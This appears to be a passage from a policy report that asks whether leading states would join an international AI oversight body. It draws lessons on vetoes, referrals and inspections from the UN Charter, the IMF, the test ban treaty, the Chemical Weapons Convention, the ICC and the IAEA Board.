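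In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studies how states bargain along the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements in which no state can do better unless another does worse. Governments that would gain from cooperating still disagreed about which of these agreements to choose, and Krasner explains the outcomes by their interests and relative power. Strong states could broadcast across borders or photograph other countries from space without anyone's consent, and no common regime emerged. But even strong states had to bargain over radio frequencies, where they needed others' cooperation because two transmitters on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals.

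Frontier AI could resemble either case. If the American government expects to stay ahead and to control the risks at home, it has little need for an agreement, as was true of a country with a powerful transmitter. But if it fears what a Chinese project might do, it needs Chinese restraint, so it has a reason to accept limits of its own.

Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, explains why states may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before. Some states would gain from the arrangement even if they were its only members, so they go ahead. This removes the status quo, which the other states would have preferred. Those states must then either join an arrangement they dislike or be excluded, which may be worse. Gruber calls the first group's ability to impose this choice "go-it-alone power".

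Gruber's leading case is the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined without anyone bullying them. The claim about Mexico is open to dispute, since its president asked for the talks in 1990, though he may have done so because Canada already had a deal with the United States. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book on the subject, Rosecrance praises Gruber's account of why states join but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have multiplied.

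The United States and China together could probably press almost any other state to join by threatening to cut off its supply of chips. A smaller state might join to keep that supply, even if it would prefer a world without training limits. It is much less clear that other states could put the same pressure on the two leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects any new international order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations. Such a coalition could share test results without the two leaders, as Chesterman and Hall propose, but it could not limit their training.

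### What an outside option does to a veto

A state's outside option is what it can obtain by acting alone or with a few allies instead of through the institution. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower bargaining with other states that hold a veto. A veto leaves things as they are if the superpower can't act outside the Security Council, but otherwise it may lead to unilateral action, which the other states might like even less. They may therefore accept a compromise they would otherwise veto, though it usually falls short of what the superpower wanted.

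States first bypassed the UN Security Council over Kosovo, then worked through it. In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authorisation from the Council, where Russia and China opposed the use of force. In June, Russia voted for resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and gave the Council a role in the settlement.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a right to sabotage a suspected data centre. By the same logic, that right might lead China to admit inspectors it could have vetoed. But the threat has to be credible, and a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state may not be. Voeten finds that uncertainty about the outside option can lead to unilateral action that every state would have preferred to avoid.

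The outside option also affects whether a state joins. Suppose a leading AI state values membership at 10 points, mainly because inspectors would check its rivals. Without a veto, it sees a 20 percent chance that the others will order a halt, which it counts as a loss of 40 points, so membership is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. With a veto, it can prevent the halt, but its rivals can also block inspections, so membership is worth 7. If it stays out and relies on its intelligence services and allies, it gets 4. The first row below uses these invented numbers, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

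| Situation | Join without a veto | Join with a veto | Stay out | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2 | 7 | 4 | Joins only with a veto |
| Quick exit cuts the possible loss from 40 to 15 | 7 | 7 | 4 | Joins either way |
| Members stop selling chips to outsiders | 2 | 7 | 1 | Joins either way |
| The state has a large technical lead | 2 | 7 | 8 | Stays out either way |

If the members cut off the state's chip supply and refuse it a veto, it joins and gets 2, which is less than the 4 it had before. This example illustrates Gruber's argument. If the state has a large lead, however, it stays out even if offered a veto.

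The other members have to decide whether to offer the leading state a veto. Suppose the body is worth 10 to them if the state joins without a veto, 5 if it joins with one, and 3 if it stays out. In the starting case they should offer the veto, because the state would otherwise stay out. If they control the chips, they should refuse it, because the state would join anyway. But the state will claim it can do well outside the body whether or not that is true. If the others mistake a true claim for a bluff and refuse the veto, the state stays out and gets 4 instead of 7, while they get 3 instead of 5.

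### San Francisco, 1945

The smaller states at the San Francisco conference attacked the veto for weeks. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition and proposed removing the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Before the votes, Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would mean having no Charter. The committee rejected Evatt's amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. It then approved the voting rule from Yalta by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

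His threat was believable because the Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it. The smaller states had to choose between a UN with the veto and no UN. They got one concession, a provision for a later conference to review the Charter, but the permanent members kept their veto over any amendment.

The great powers had not settled everything in advance, however. The Soviet Union at first wanted the veto to cover even the discussion of a dispute. The United States refused, and President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow. Stalin gave way in early June. The Soviet Union thus joined with less than it had first demanded, and Washington or Beijing might do the same if either one day asks for a veto at every stage of an AI case.

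The conference supports the conjecture that states grant others control to get them to join, but nobody tested whether the United States or the Soviet Union would have stayed out without the veto. A veto was not enough to bring the United States, the leading state, into the League of Nations. The League's Council generally needed unanimity, so the United States could have blocked most decisions from a permanent seat. The US Senate still rejected membership, largely because members had a duty to defend each other against attack.

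### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills. Votes mostly follow each member's financial contribution, and the United States holds about 16.5 percent of them. The most important decisions, including changes to members' contributions and amendments to the founding treaty, need 85 percent of the vote. Any group with more than 15 percent can therefore block these decisions, and the United States is the only member that can do so alone. When its share was heading below 20 percent in the 1970s, the members raised the threshold for several decisions from 80 percent to 85, which preserved the American veto.

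With a veto, one member can hold up the rest for years. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave China and other emerging economies more votes. The reform could not take effect without US consent, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

But an ordinary loan needs only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States can't stop one by itself. It joined a body where it can block changes to the rules but can be outvoted on a particular loan. An AI treaty could do the same by giving the leading states a veto over new training limits but not over inspections under limits they have already accepted. The comparison is imperfect, because an unwelcome inspection of an American laboratory would harm the United States far more than a loan to Argentina that it dislikes.

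China joined on worse terms. It holds about 6 percent of the votes and cannot block any decision without allies, yet it has been an active member since 1980. It has also built an alternative where it can veto the main decisions. In 2013 it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where those decisions need three quarters of the votes and China now has more than a quarter.

### The nuclear test ban

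The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is not in force. Of the 44, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

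The rule gives each of the 44 a veto over the whole treaty, and a state can use it by doing nothing. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a rule that would include India. India objected to being listed and refused to sign, so the requirement meant to bring it in has helped to keep the treaty out of force. The rule also keeps the willing states from doing what Gruber describes, because they can't put the treaty into force and leave the others to choose between joining and exclusion.

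It is unclear whether the lack of a veto over inspections kept leading states out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve an inspection, and no state has a veto. Britain and France still ratified it in 1998, and Russia in 2000. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Opponents mostly argued that other states could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own weapons again, and a US veto over inspections would have addressed neither objection.

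### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that powerful states will sometimes join a body they can't block. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The United States and China ratified it on 25 April 1997, and Russia followed in November. Its 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a permanent seat or a veto. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

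The United States and Russia gave up the two largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, about 70,000 tonnes in total, and international inspectors watched them destroy all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Inspectors also regularly visit chemical plants in all three countries.

Russia has since lost important votes without leaving. In 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, over its objections, to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, thus remained in a body where it had neither a veto nor a seat on the council.

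The rule for when the convention took effect helps to explain the American decision. It would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, with or without the United States, and Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996. If the Senate refused, American companies would face restrictions on trade in certain chemicals, and the government would have no seat on the council. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed, and the United States ratified it four days before it took effect. Here the willing states had some go-it-alone power over the strongest one. But the United States had helped to negotiate the treaty and had already decided to give up its chemical weapons, so they hadn't imposed it on an unwilling government.

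Congress then passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention contains no such exception and does not allow reservations to its articles, so a refusal would probably break the treaty, though it would be legal under American law. The Senate had also insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis.

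This law is close to the escape clause that Koremenos and colleagues describe, except that the United States wrote it alone. It does not let the President stop an inspection in Russia or China, but it covers the case that matters most for oversight, in which the suspect is the state that can refuse. Even if a future AI treaty had no veto, Congress could pass a similar law the following year.

American governments had wavered over these inspections before. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any place and time, which the Soviet Union was widely expected to reject. When the Soviet government accepted the principle in 1987, American defence and intelligence officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own sites, and in 1991 the United States asked for weaker rules. Under the final text, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit which rooms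 inspectors enter, as long as it tries to address the suspicion in some other way.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one. The convention is strong evidence that powerful states will join without a veto and accept regular inspections of declared sites, but nothing under it has shown whether they would open a secret site to inspectors sent by a rival.

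### How far these cases apply to frontier AI

The value of the technology explains more of this record than the voting rules do. By the 1990s chemical weapons added little to the power of states that had nuclear weapons, and the United States had begun destroying its stockpile before it joined the convention. Nuclear weapons mattered far more, and the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan to control them without a veto. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as important to their armed forces and economies, which makes it much closer to nuclear weapons than to chemical weapons. A leading state would therefore demand a great deal before it let others order a halt.

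Whether a state already has the technology is less decisive. The United States and Russia gave up chemical weapons they already had. The US Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests, even though the country had already carried out more than a thousand and a ban would have preserved its advantage in test data. Having a technology probably makes leading states more willing to agree when the treaty lets them keep it. An AI treaty that let companies keep selling existing models and limited only the training of stronger ones would be easier for those states to accept than one that required giving up the models, but their lead would lose value as others caught up.

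A comparison with chemical weapons looks too optimistic because AI is harder to inspect without exposing secrets. At a chemical plant, the host can cover sensitive machinery while inspectors take samples from a pipe. If a host switches off the computers in a data centre, it hides what inspectors came to check. An inspector with deep access could also help steal a finished model, which, unlike a chemical plant, can be carried away. Better ways to check a training run without revealing the model would protect secrets and so reduce what states risk by joining without a veto.

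A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice and the IMF at once, while the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Easy exit makes it less risky for a state to join a body it can't block. With AI, however, a state that kept its chips could leave when inspectors came close and resume training soon after. To prevent this, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable much of its hardware, which would make leaving harder and a veto more attractive.

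These features suggest that the United States and China might accept incident reporting, common tests or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons even if they had no veto. They would probably refuse a body that could stop their most advanced training runs, unless they feared each other's projects more than outside control. Even then, they might settle for a veto over new limits, as in the IMF, and accept inspections under existing limits. The record gives little support for opening negotiations by offering them a veto over every inspection.

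The record is also biased because negotiators tend to drop designs they expect a great power to reject before those designs reach a vote. When states stay out, there is little evidence of what would have brought them in. Their governments may blame the lack of a veto when they object to the body's whole purpose, or demand a veto as a bargaining position. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor can open cases without the Security Council's permission. Their absence is equally consistent with the claim that they would have joined if they could block cases and the claim that they would never have let a foreign court try their soldiers.

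## What happened when the Security Council could refer and suspend criminal cases

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court, but as permanent members of the UN Security Council they have some control over the court through referrals and deferrals. The Council voted on three referrals and three deferrals between 2002 and 2014.

### Three ways to open a case

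Article 13 of the *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, sets out three ways to open a case. The table leaves out the crime of aggression, which has narrower rules.

| Who opens the case | Whom the Court can reach | Who can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member state | Nationals of member states, and anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory | The prosecutor, by finding no reasonable basis to investigate |
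| The Security Council, under Article 13(b) | Anyone who commits a crime in the situation it refers, even in a country outside the Court | Any permanent member, any seven Council members, or the prosecutor |
| The prosecutor, under Article 15 | The same people as when a member state opens the case | A panel of judges, which must authorise the investigation |

A referral covers a whole situation, such as a war, and the prosecutor chooses the suspects. The Council therefore can't order the prosecution of one general and spare another on the same side.

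The rule on territory exposes Americans to the Court even though their country never joined. Afghanistan is a member and Iraq is not, so the Court has jurisdiction over an American soldier who tortures a prisoner in Kabul but not over one who does so in Baghdad. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller traces the American objection to an old principle that no international body may judge a state without its consent. He replies that any state may already try foreigners for atrocities committed abroad, so states should be able to pool that power in a court.

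### How negotiators reversed the default

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a draft statute for the Court in 1994. Under the draft, if the Security Council was dealing with a conflict as a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, nobody could start a prosecution arising from it "unless the Security Council otherwise decides". Permission would have needed nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could have blocked a case. The draft also did not let the prosecutor start a case alone.

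During the negotiations that followed, Singapore proposed a compromise under which cases would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. Britain was the first permanent member to support the idea, and negotiators later added a time limit. The final Article 16, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires the Council to pass a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter for each twelve-month halt and each renewal.

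The change from the 1994 draft to Article 16 matters most when the Council is divided. Suppose France wants a prosecution over a war on the Council's agenda and China opposes it. China could have blocked the case with its veto under the 1994 draft, but under Article 16 France can use its veto to keep the case open, even if the other fourteen members want to suspend it.

Many smaller states wanted still less Council control. According to the UN record of the 1998 conference in Rome, South Africa's delegate said on behalf of southern African countries that neither individual states nor the Council should dictate to the prosecutor. The conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China were among the seven that voted against it.

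### The record of votes

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2002 | Defer cases against peacekeepers from states outside the Court | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| June 2003 | Renew that deferral | 12 | 0 | 3 | Adopted |
| June 2004 | Renew it again | – | – | – | Withdrawn before a vote |
| March 2005 | Refer Darfur | 11 | 0 | 4 | Adopted |
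| February 2011 | Refer Libya | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| November 2013 | Defer the cases against Kenya's leaders | 7 | 0 | 8 | Failed |
| May 2014 | Refer Syria | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed |

### Peacekeepers, 2002 to 2004

The United States was the first to use Article 16. On 30 June 2002, the day before the Court's statute took effect, it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia because the Court might prosecute American peacekeepers. Peacekeeping missions end unless the Council renews them, so the United States could threaten to close one after another with its veto.

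Two weeks later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422. It asked the Court not to take up cases for twelve months against personnel from non-member states over their conduct in operations that the UN had set up or authorised. No such case existed at the time. Canada and other members of the Court protested that Article 16 was meant for deferring particular cases, not for deferring cases against a whole class of people in advance.

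Resolution 1487 renewed the deferral in June 2003, but France, Germany and Syria abstained. By the following June, newspapers had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan had urged the Council not to renew the deferral. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft, so the deferral expired without a vote.

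By then American diplomats had found protection that did not expire. They were signing agreements in which other governments promised not to hand Americans over to the Court, and had 99 of them by March 2005. They had also persuaded the Council to add a clause to resolution 1497 of August 2003, which authorized a force for Liberia. The clause gave each contributing state that was not a party to the Court sole jurisdiction over its own personnel. It had no end date, so this time the United States did not need another vote to keep its protection.

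### The referrals of Darfur and Libya

In early 2005 a UN commission of inquiry recommended that the Council refer Darfur to the Court. The UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) records that the United States wanted a new tribunal in Africa and China preferred trials in Sudan's own courts, but both abstained rather than block the referral.

The American delegate, Anne Patterson, explained that her government had let the resolution pass partly because paragraph 6, added "at our request", protected Americans. The paragraph gave every state outside the Court except Sudan exclusive jurisdiction over its own personnel in operations in Sudan that the Council or the African Union had authorised.

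Several supporters of the Court disliked the exemptions attached to the referral. Brazil favoured a referral but abstained because of them. The Philippines voted in favour but warned that paragraph 6 was "killing" the Court's credibility. Algeria, which had wanted the African Union to take charge, complained of double standards. Greece said it preferred a referral with exceptions to no referral at all. Argentina hoped that such clauses would not become standard practice.

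The Council used almost the same clause for Libya six years later. Paragraph 6 of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1970 (2011)* leaves nationals of states outside the Court to their own countries' courts for acts in operations in Libya that the Council has authorised. Three weeks later the Council authorised air strikes. If an American and a British pilot had then bombed the same hospital, the Court would have had jurisdiction over only the British pilot, because Britain is a member and the United States is not.

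It is unclear whether the Council can limit a referral in this way. Opinio Juris' *Can the Security Council Define the Limits of a “Situation”?* (2011) raised the question the day after the Libya vote and suggested that the United States may have wanted the clause to restate its position on the Court's jurisdiction. Argentina later argued that the Council cannot amend the Rome Statute and that the Court must judge the extent of its own jurisdiction. The prosecutor does not seem to have charged anyone the clauses protect, so the judges have not had to decide.

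China's votes are hard to explain by principle alone. In 2005 it said it could not accept the Court's jurisdiction against the will of a state that had not joined. In 2011 it voted to refer Libya, which had not joined either. By then, Libya's UN diplomats had broken with Muammar Gaddafi and supported the referral, which may have made China's vote easier.

### The vetoed referral of Syria

In May 2014 France proposed referring Syria, where the war had killed more than 160,000 people. Sixty-five states sponsored the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it. Both had previously voted to refer Libya, and Russia had also voted to refer Darfur.

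The UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014) records Russia's and China's objections to the new draft referral. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Libyan referral had inflamed the conflict there and that the new draft would prepare the ground for a military intervention. He also pointed out that the United States recommended the Court for others while insisting on an exemption for its own citizens. China said a forced referral would damage peace talks, and France replied that there was no peace process.

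Diplomats said that the United States also attached a condition to its support, agreeing to back the draft only after making sure that the Court could not prosecute Israel over its occupation of the Golan Heights (The Moscow Times, 2014). Chad, which voted for the referral, said that victims would find the exemptions hard to accept.

Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Council that nobody had put forward such a draft earlier because supporters had expected a veto. That expectation alone had thus prevented a vote for much of the war's first three years. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that collects evidence for future trials. The body can help national prosecutors, but it cannot give the Court jurisdiction over Syria.

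These three votes show that the Council used its referral power selectively. It referred the situations in two countries whose governments had no permanent member willing to veto a referral, but not the situation in a third, whose government had two. But by late 2013 the Council had referred only two of the eight situations before the Court. Britain's ambassador said that year that African member states had asked for five, and the prosecutor had opened the eighth, Kenya, under Article 15.

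### The failed deferral for Kenya

More than a thousand people died in the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election. The prosecutor charged six people, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who were elected president and deputy president in 2013. The African Union then asked the Council to suspend their cases for a year.

Supporters argued that Kenya was fighting terrorism in Somalia and at home, where gunmen had attacked a Nairobi shopping centre in September, and that its leaders could not direct that fight from a courtroom in The Hague. Opponents replied that the Court was already adjusting its timetable. According to the UN Security Council's *7060th meeting* (2013), Luxembourg and Britain also thought the request failed the legal test because the trials did not in themselves threaten international peace.

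The draft resolution failed without a veto, getting seven of the nine votes it needed. All seven came from states that were not members of the Court: Azerbaijan, China, Morocco, Pakistan, Russia, Rwanda and Togo. Eight states abstained, the United States and seven members of the Court. Under the default in the 1994 draft statute, China or Russia could have blocked any case arising from a conflict the Council was dealing with, and the African Union would have needed the support of only one permanent member.

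Both cases collapsed anyway. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014 for lack of evidence and complained that Kenya's government had not cooperated. Judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016, and one of them cited interference with witnesses and political meddling. The cases had been protected from the Council under Article 16, but that article gave the court no power to make a suspect's own government hand over documents.

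### After a referral

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, defended the Darfur referral by arguing that only the Council could give the Court jurisdiction there, since Sudan had not joined the Court. That is a good reason to have the power, even if the Council uses it selectively. The United States and the African Union had each suggested a different venue, but neither venue existed yet, and the Court could start at once.

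The Council did little to help the Court after referring Darfur and Libya to it. It provided no UN money for either case and left the cost to the Court's members and voluntary donors. The United States warned in 2005 that it might withhold funds if anyone tried to change this. Argentina objected in 2014 that only the General Assembly may decide how the UN spends its money.

The Court has no police. It issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, but he kept visiting other countries, including members of the Court that had a duty to arrest him. Judges reported several of these governments to the Council, which took no action against them. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because it had not supported them.

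Even so, the Court convicted one of its Darfur suspects, the militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, of war crimes and crimes against humanity in October 2025. He had surrendered in 2020, and the Court could not have tried him without the referral. In Libya, rebels killed Gaddafi eight months after the referral, and the authorities never handed over his son Saif al-Islam, whom the Court also wanted.

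### Sanctions on the Court

The prosecutor opened the investigations that most angered Washington without a referral from the Council. One, in Afghanistan, covered American personnel. Another, in the Palestinian territories, led to an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. The United States had little hope of suspending either, because France and Britain belong to the Court and could each veto a deferral. Russia has the same problem with the Court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin.

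Russia and the United States both pressured the Court from outside. Russia put the Court's prosecutor and several judges on its wanted list. The United States had sanctioned court officials in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, and President Biden lifted those sanctions. Trump resumed sanctions in February 2025. In August of that year he sanctioned two judges and both deputy prosecutors, and TRT World's *US imposes fresh sanctions on four ICC judges, prosecutors* notes that one of the judges had presided over the panel that issued Netanyahu's warrant. By August 2026 the US sanctions covered nine of the Court's eighteen judges, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Because of the sanctions, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost the use of her credit cards.

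On 9 October 2026 the American government sanctioned the Court itself. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued licences that let the Court keep operating for 180 days, which gives its members until April 2027 to negotiate. Eight American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement.

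The Court had prepared for the sanctions by moving some office computers from Microsoft software to open-source programs and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). The same report says the Court had already given the inquiry into American soldiers in Afghanistan a lower priority, while Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) says the Court had closed the inquiry. Either way, the concession did not satisfy the US government, which wants the Court to stop claiming jurisdiction over Americans.

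Rubio also said he would press the Court's 125 member states to withdraw. The Associated Press counted five that had announced their departure in the year to August 2026. It is unclear how many did so because of American pressure. Chad and Venezuela announced their plans after Rubio's campaign began, but the Court was also investigating Venezuela.

The United States' attacks on the International Criminal Court are some of the best evidence for the view that leading states must hold a veto. Patterson said in 2005 that the Court should prosecute nationals of non-member states only if the Security Council decided it should or the state involved consented. If the Court had accepted this limit, the United States would have had less reason to attack it. But the Court could then have prosecuted Americans, Russians or Chinese only with their own governments' permission.

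### What an AI body could take from the Court

An AI treaty could copy the Court's rule that more than one party can open a case. If a council of leading states refused to open one, another member or an independent official could still do so. The treaty could also copy the rule that a deferral needs a vote and expires unless it is renewed. Under that rule, the United States lost its protection for peacekeepers in 2004. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a related default for sanctions.

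Exemptions from an AI treaty would do more damage than they did in Darfur. Paragraph 6 mostly protected peacekeepers and support staff, while Sudanese forces and militias had committed most of the crimes. If the United States stayed outside the treaty and obtained a similar clause for American companies, the treaty would not cover many of the most advanced developers.

The largest difference is that criminal cases follow harm, while AI oversight is meant to begin before any occurs. In 2014 the Council had seen a report based on 55,000 photographs of dead and tortured Syrians, and two members still blocked the referral. A body seeking to inspect a data centre might have only a whistleblower's account and some unexplained purchases of chips. A government could much more easily argue, sometimes correctly, that nothing had happened.

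Delay could also do more harm to an AI inspection than to a criminal case. The Court could still punish Abd-Al-Rahman when it convicted him more than twenty years after his crimes, but an inspection could become useless within a year. One remedy would be for any deferral of an inspection to also suspend the suspected training run, so that the developer would gain nothing by waiting. A rival could abuse this rule by making false accusations, so the deferral would have to be limited to days or weeks.

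The test that Britain and Luxembourg applied to Kenya would offer less protection in an AI treaty. A government would find it hard to show that a trial threatens international peace, but it could much more plausibly claim that an inspection threatens its own security, because inspectors might learn how to steal a model. The treaty would need to specify who judges such a claim, and the host government should not be the only judge.

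The Court's rule on territory might be the most useful part to copy. Members could let an AI body inspect every data centre on their soil, including those that American or Chinese companies own. Weller's argument about pooling existing powers supports this, since each government can already regulate data centres on its own territory. The argument does not extend to a data centre in Virginia or Shenzhen, because other states have no power over it that they could pool. Washington might also treat inspections of American companies abroad much as it treats the Court's jurisdiction over American soldiers. The body should therefore arrange banking, software and computing power that the United States cannot cut off before it opens its first case.

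## What happened when an inspection agency's board controlled referral

The International Criminal Court receives referrals from the Security Council, whereas in nuclear oversight the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether to refer a case to the Council. The board decides by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Proposals for an AI agency often use the IAEA as a model, so what its board has been able to do is relevant to them.

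### From inspection to referral

Most of the agency's oversight needs no trigger. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check it routinely under standing agreements. The director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites the previous year (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)).

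The trigger matters once inspectors find a breach or a state keeps them out. Article XII.C of the agency's statute then provides for five steps:

1. The inspectors report the non-compliance to the director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct it at once.
5. The Board reports it to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

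The Board can take the last three steps one after another or together, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, a journal article on the procedure.

Some writers on AI describe this process as automatic. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research institutions a veto over military uses of AI and cites the IAEA as a precedent. It says that persistent violations trigger "mandatory referral" to the Security Council, and that the Council then imposed sanctions without further political negotiation.

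Sahoo and colleagues' claim that the consequences were automatic has some basis in the statute, under which the Board "shall" report non-compliance. But this duty begins only after the Board has found non-compliance, and the statute neither defines the term nor sets a deadline for deciding. Even after a finding, the Board has treated the report as a separate decision. It waited more than four months to report Iran after a finding in 2005, and almost fifteen months after another in 2025. The Council must then vote on any sanctions, and a permanent member can veto them. Sahoo and colleagues contradict their claim later in the same appendix, where they acknowledge that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) correctly write that the Board "can" escalate a case.

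The Board can also bring a matter to the Security Council without finding a breach. Under Article III.B.4 of the IAEA statute, the agency must notify the Council if its work raises questions within the Council's competence, but whether it does so too depends on the Board's judgement.

### Who sits on the Board

The Board has 35 members with one vote each. A finding of non-compliance needs more votes in favour than against, and abstentions do not count. At least 24 members must be present, so 12 could in principle prevent a vote by staying away.

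Wasil and colleagues count 13 Board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for states that the agency's full membership elects to two-year terms. Each year the outgoing Board fills the first group. It chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium, and the most advanced member from each region the ten do not cover. The five permanent members of the Security Council keep their seats from year to year under this rule, but they have no more votes than elected members.

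Deciding which country is most advanced can be political. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but was under apartheid. South Africa got the seat back only after apartheid ended.

If an AI agency used the same rule, the United States and China would clearly qualify. The other places would depend on what the agency measured. Counting developers and research might favour Britain, France and Canada, while counting data centres might favour the Gulf states. If the agency also counted the production of inputs, as the IAEA does, South Korea would qualify for its memory chips and the Netherlands for ASML's machines. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would almost certainly oppose its membership. Regional seats might go to Brazil and South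 Africa.

Apart from China, most of the likely candidates for reserved seats are American allies or partners, so China might regard those seats as an American bloc and ask for more elected ones. The balance of seats would be hard to change later. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board to 43 members is still not in force.

### The six states the Board has reported

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq had already lost a war, Romania's government had fallen and Libya had confessed before the IAEA's Board acted on their cases.

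The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, after the Gulf War, after inspectors with special powers from the Security Council had uncovered a secret weapons programme. The Council was already in charge of the case and condemned Iraq the following month. In 1992, Romania's new government revealed that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board reported this to the Council for information only. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. On 10 March 2004, the Board reported Libya's past breaches to the Council without a vote, again for information, and praised the country's cooperation.

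The other three cases divided the Board. The table includes the later votes on Iran.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1993 | Report North Korea | 28 | 2 | 4 | Russia for, China against |
| February 2003 | Report North Korea again | 31 | 0 | 2 | China for, Russia abstained |
| September 2005 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Both abstained |
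| February 2006 | Report Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | Both for |
| June 2011 | Find Syria in non-compliance and report it | 17 | 6 | 11 | Both against |
| June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Both against |
| September 2026 | Report Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | Both against |

Syria's case went to the Council with the support of 17 of 35 members. If abstentions had counted as votes against, that decision would have tied at 17 to 17 and failed, while the other six decisions would still have passed. All seven would also have passed under a threshold of two thirds of the votes cast. If the threshold had been two thirds of all 35 seats, or 24 votes, four of the seven would have failed, including the 2026 referral. How an AI board treats abstentions may therefore matter more than whether it requires a simple majority or two thirds, since many governments would rather abstain than vote against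 the United States or China.

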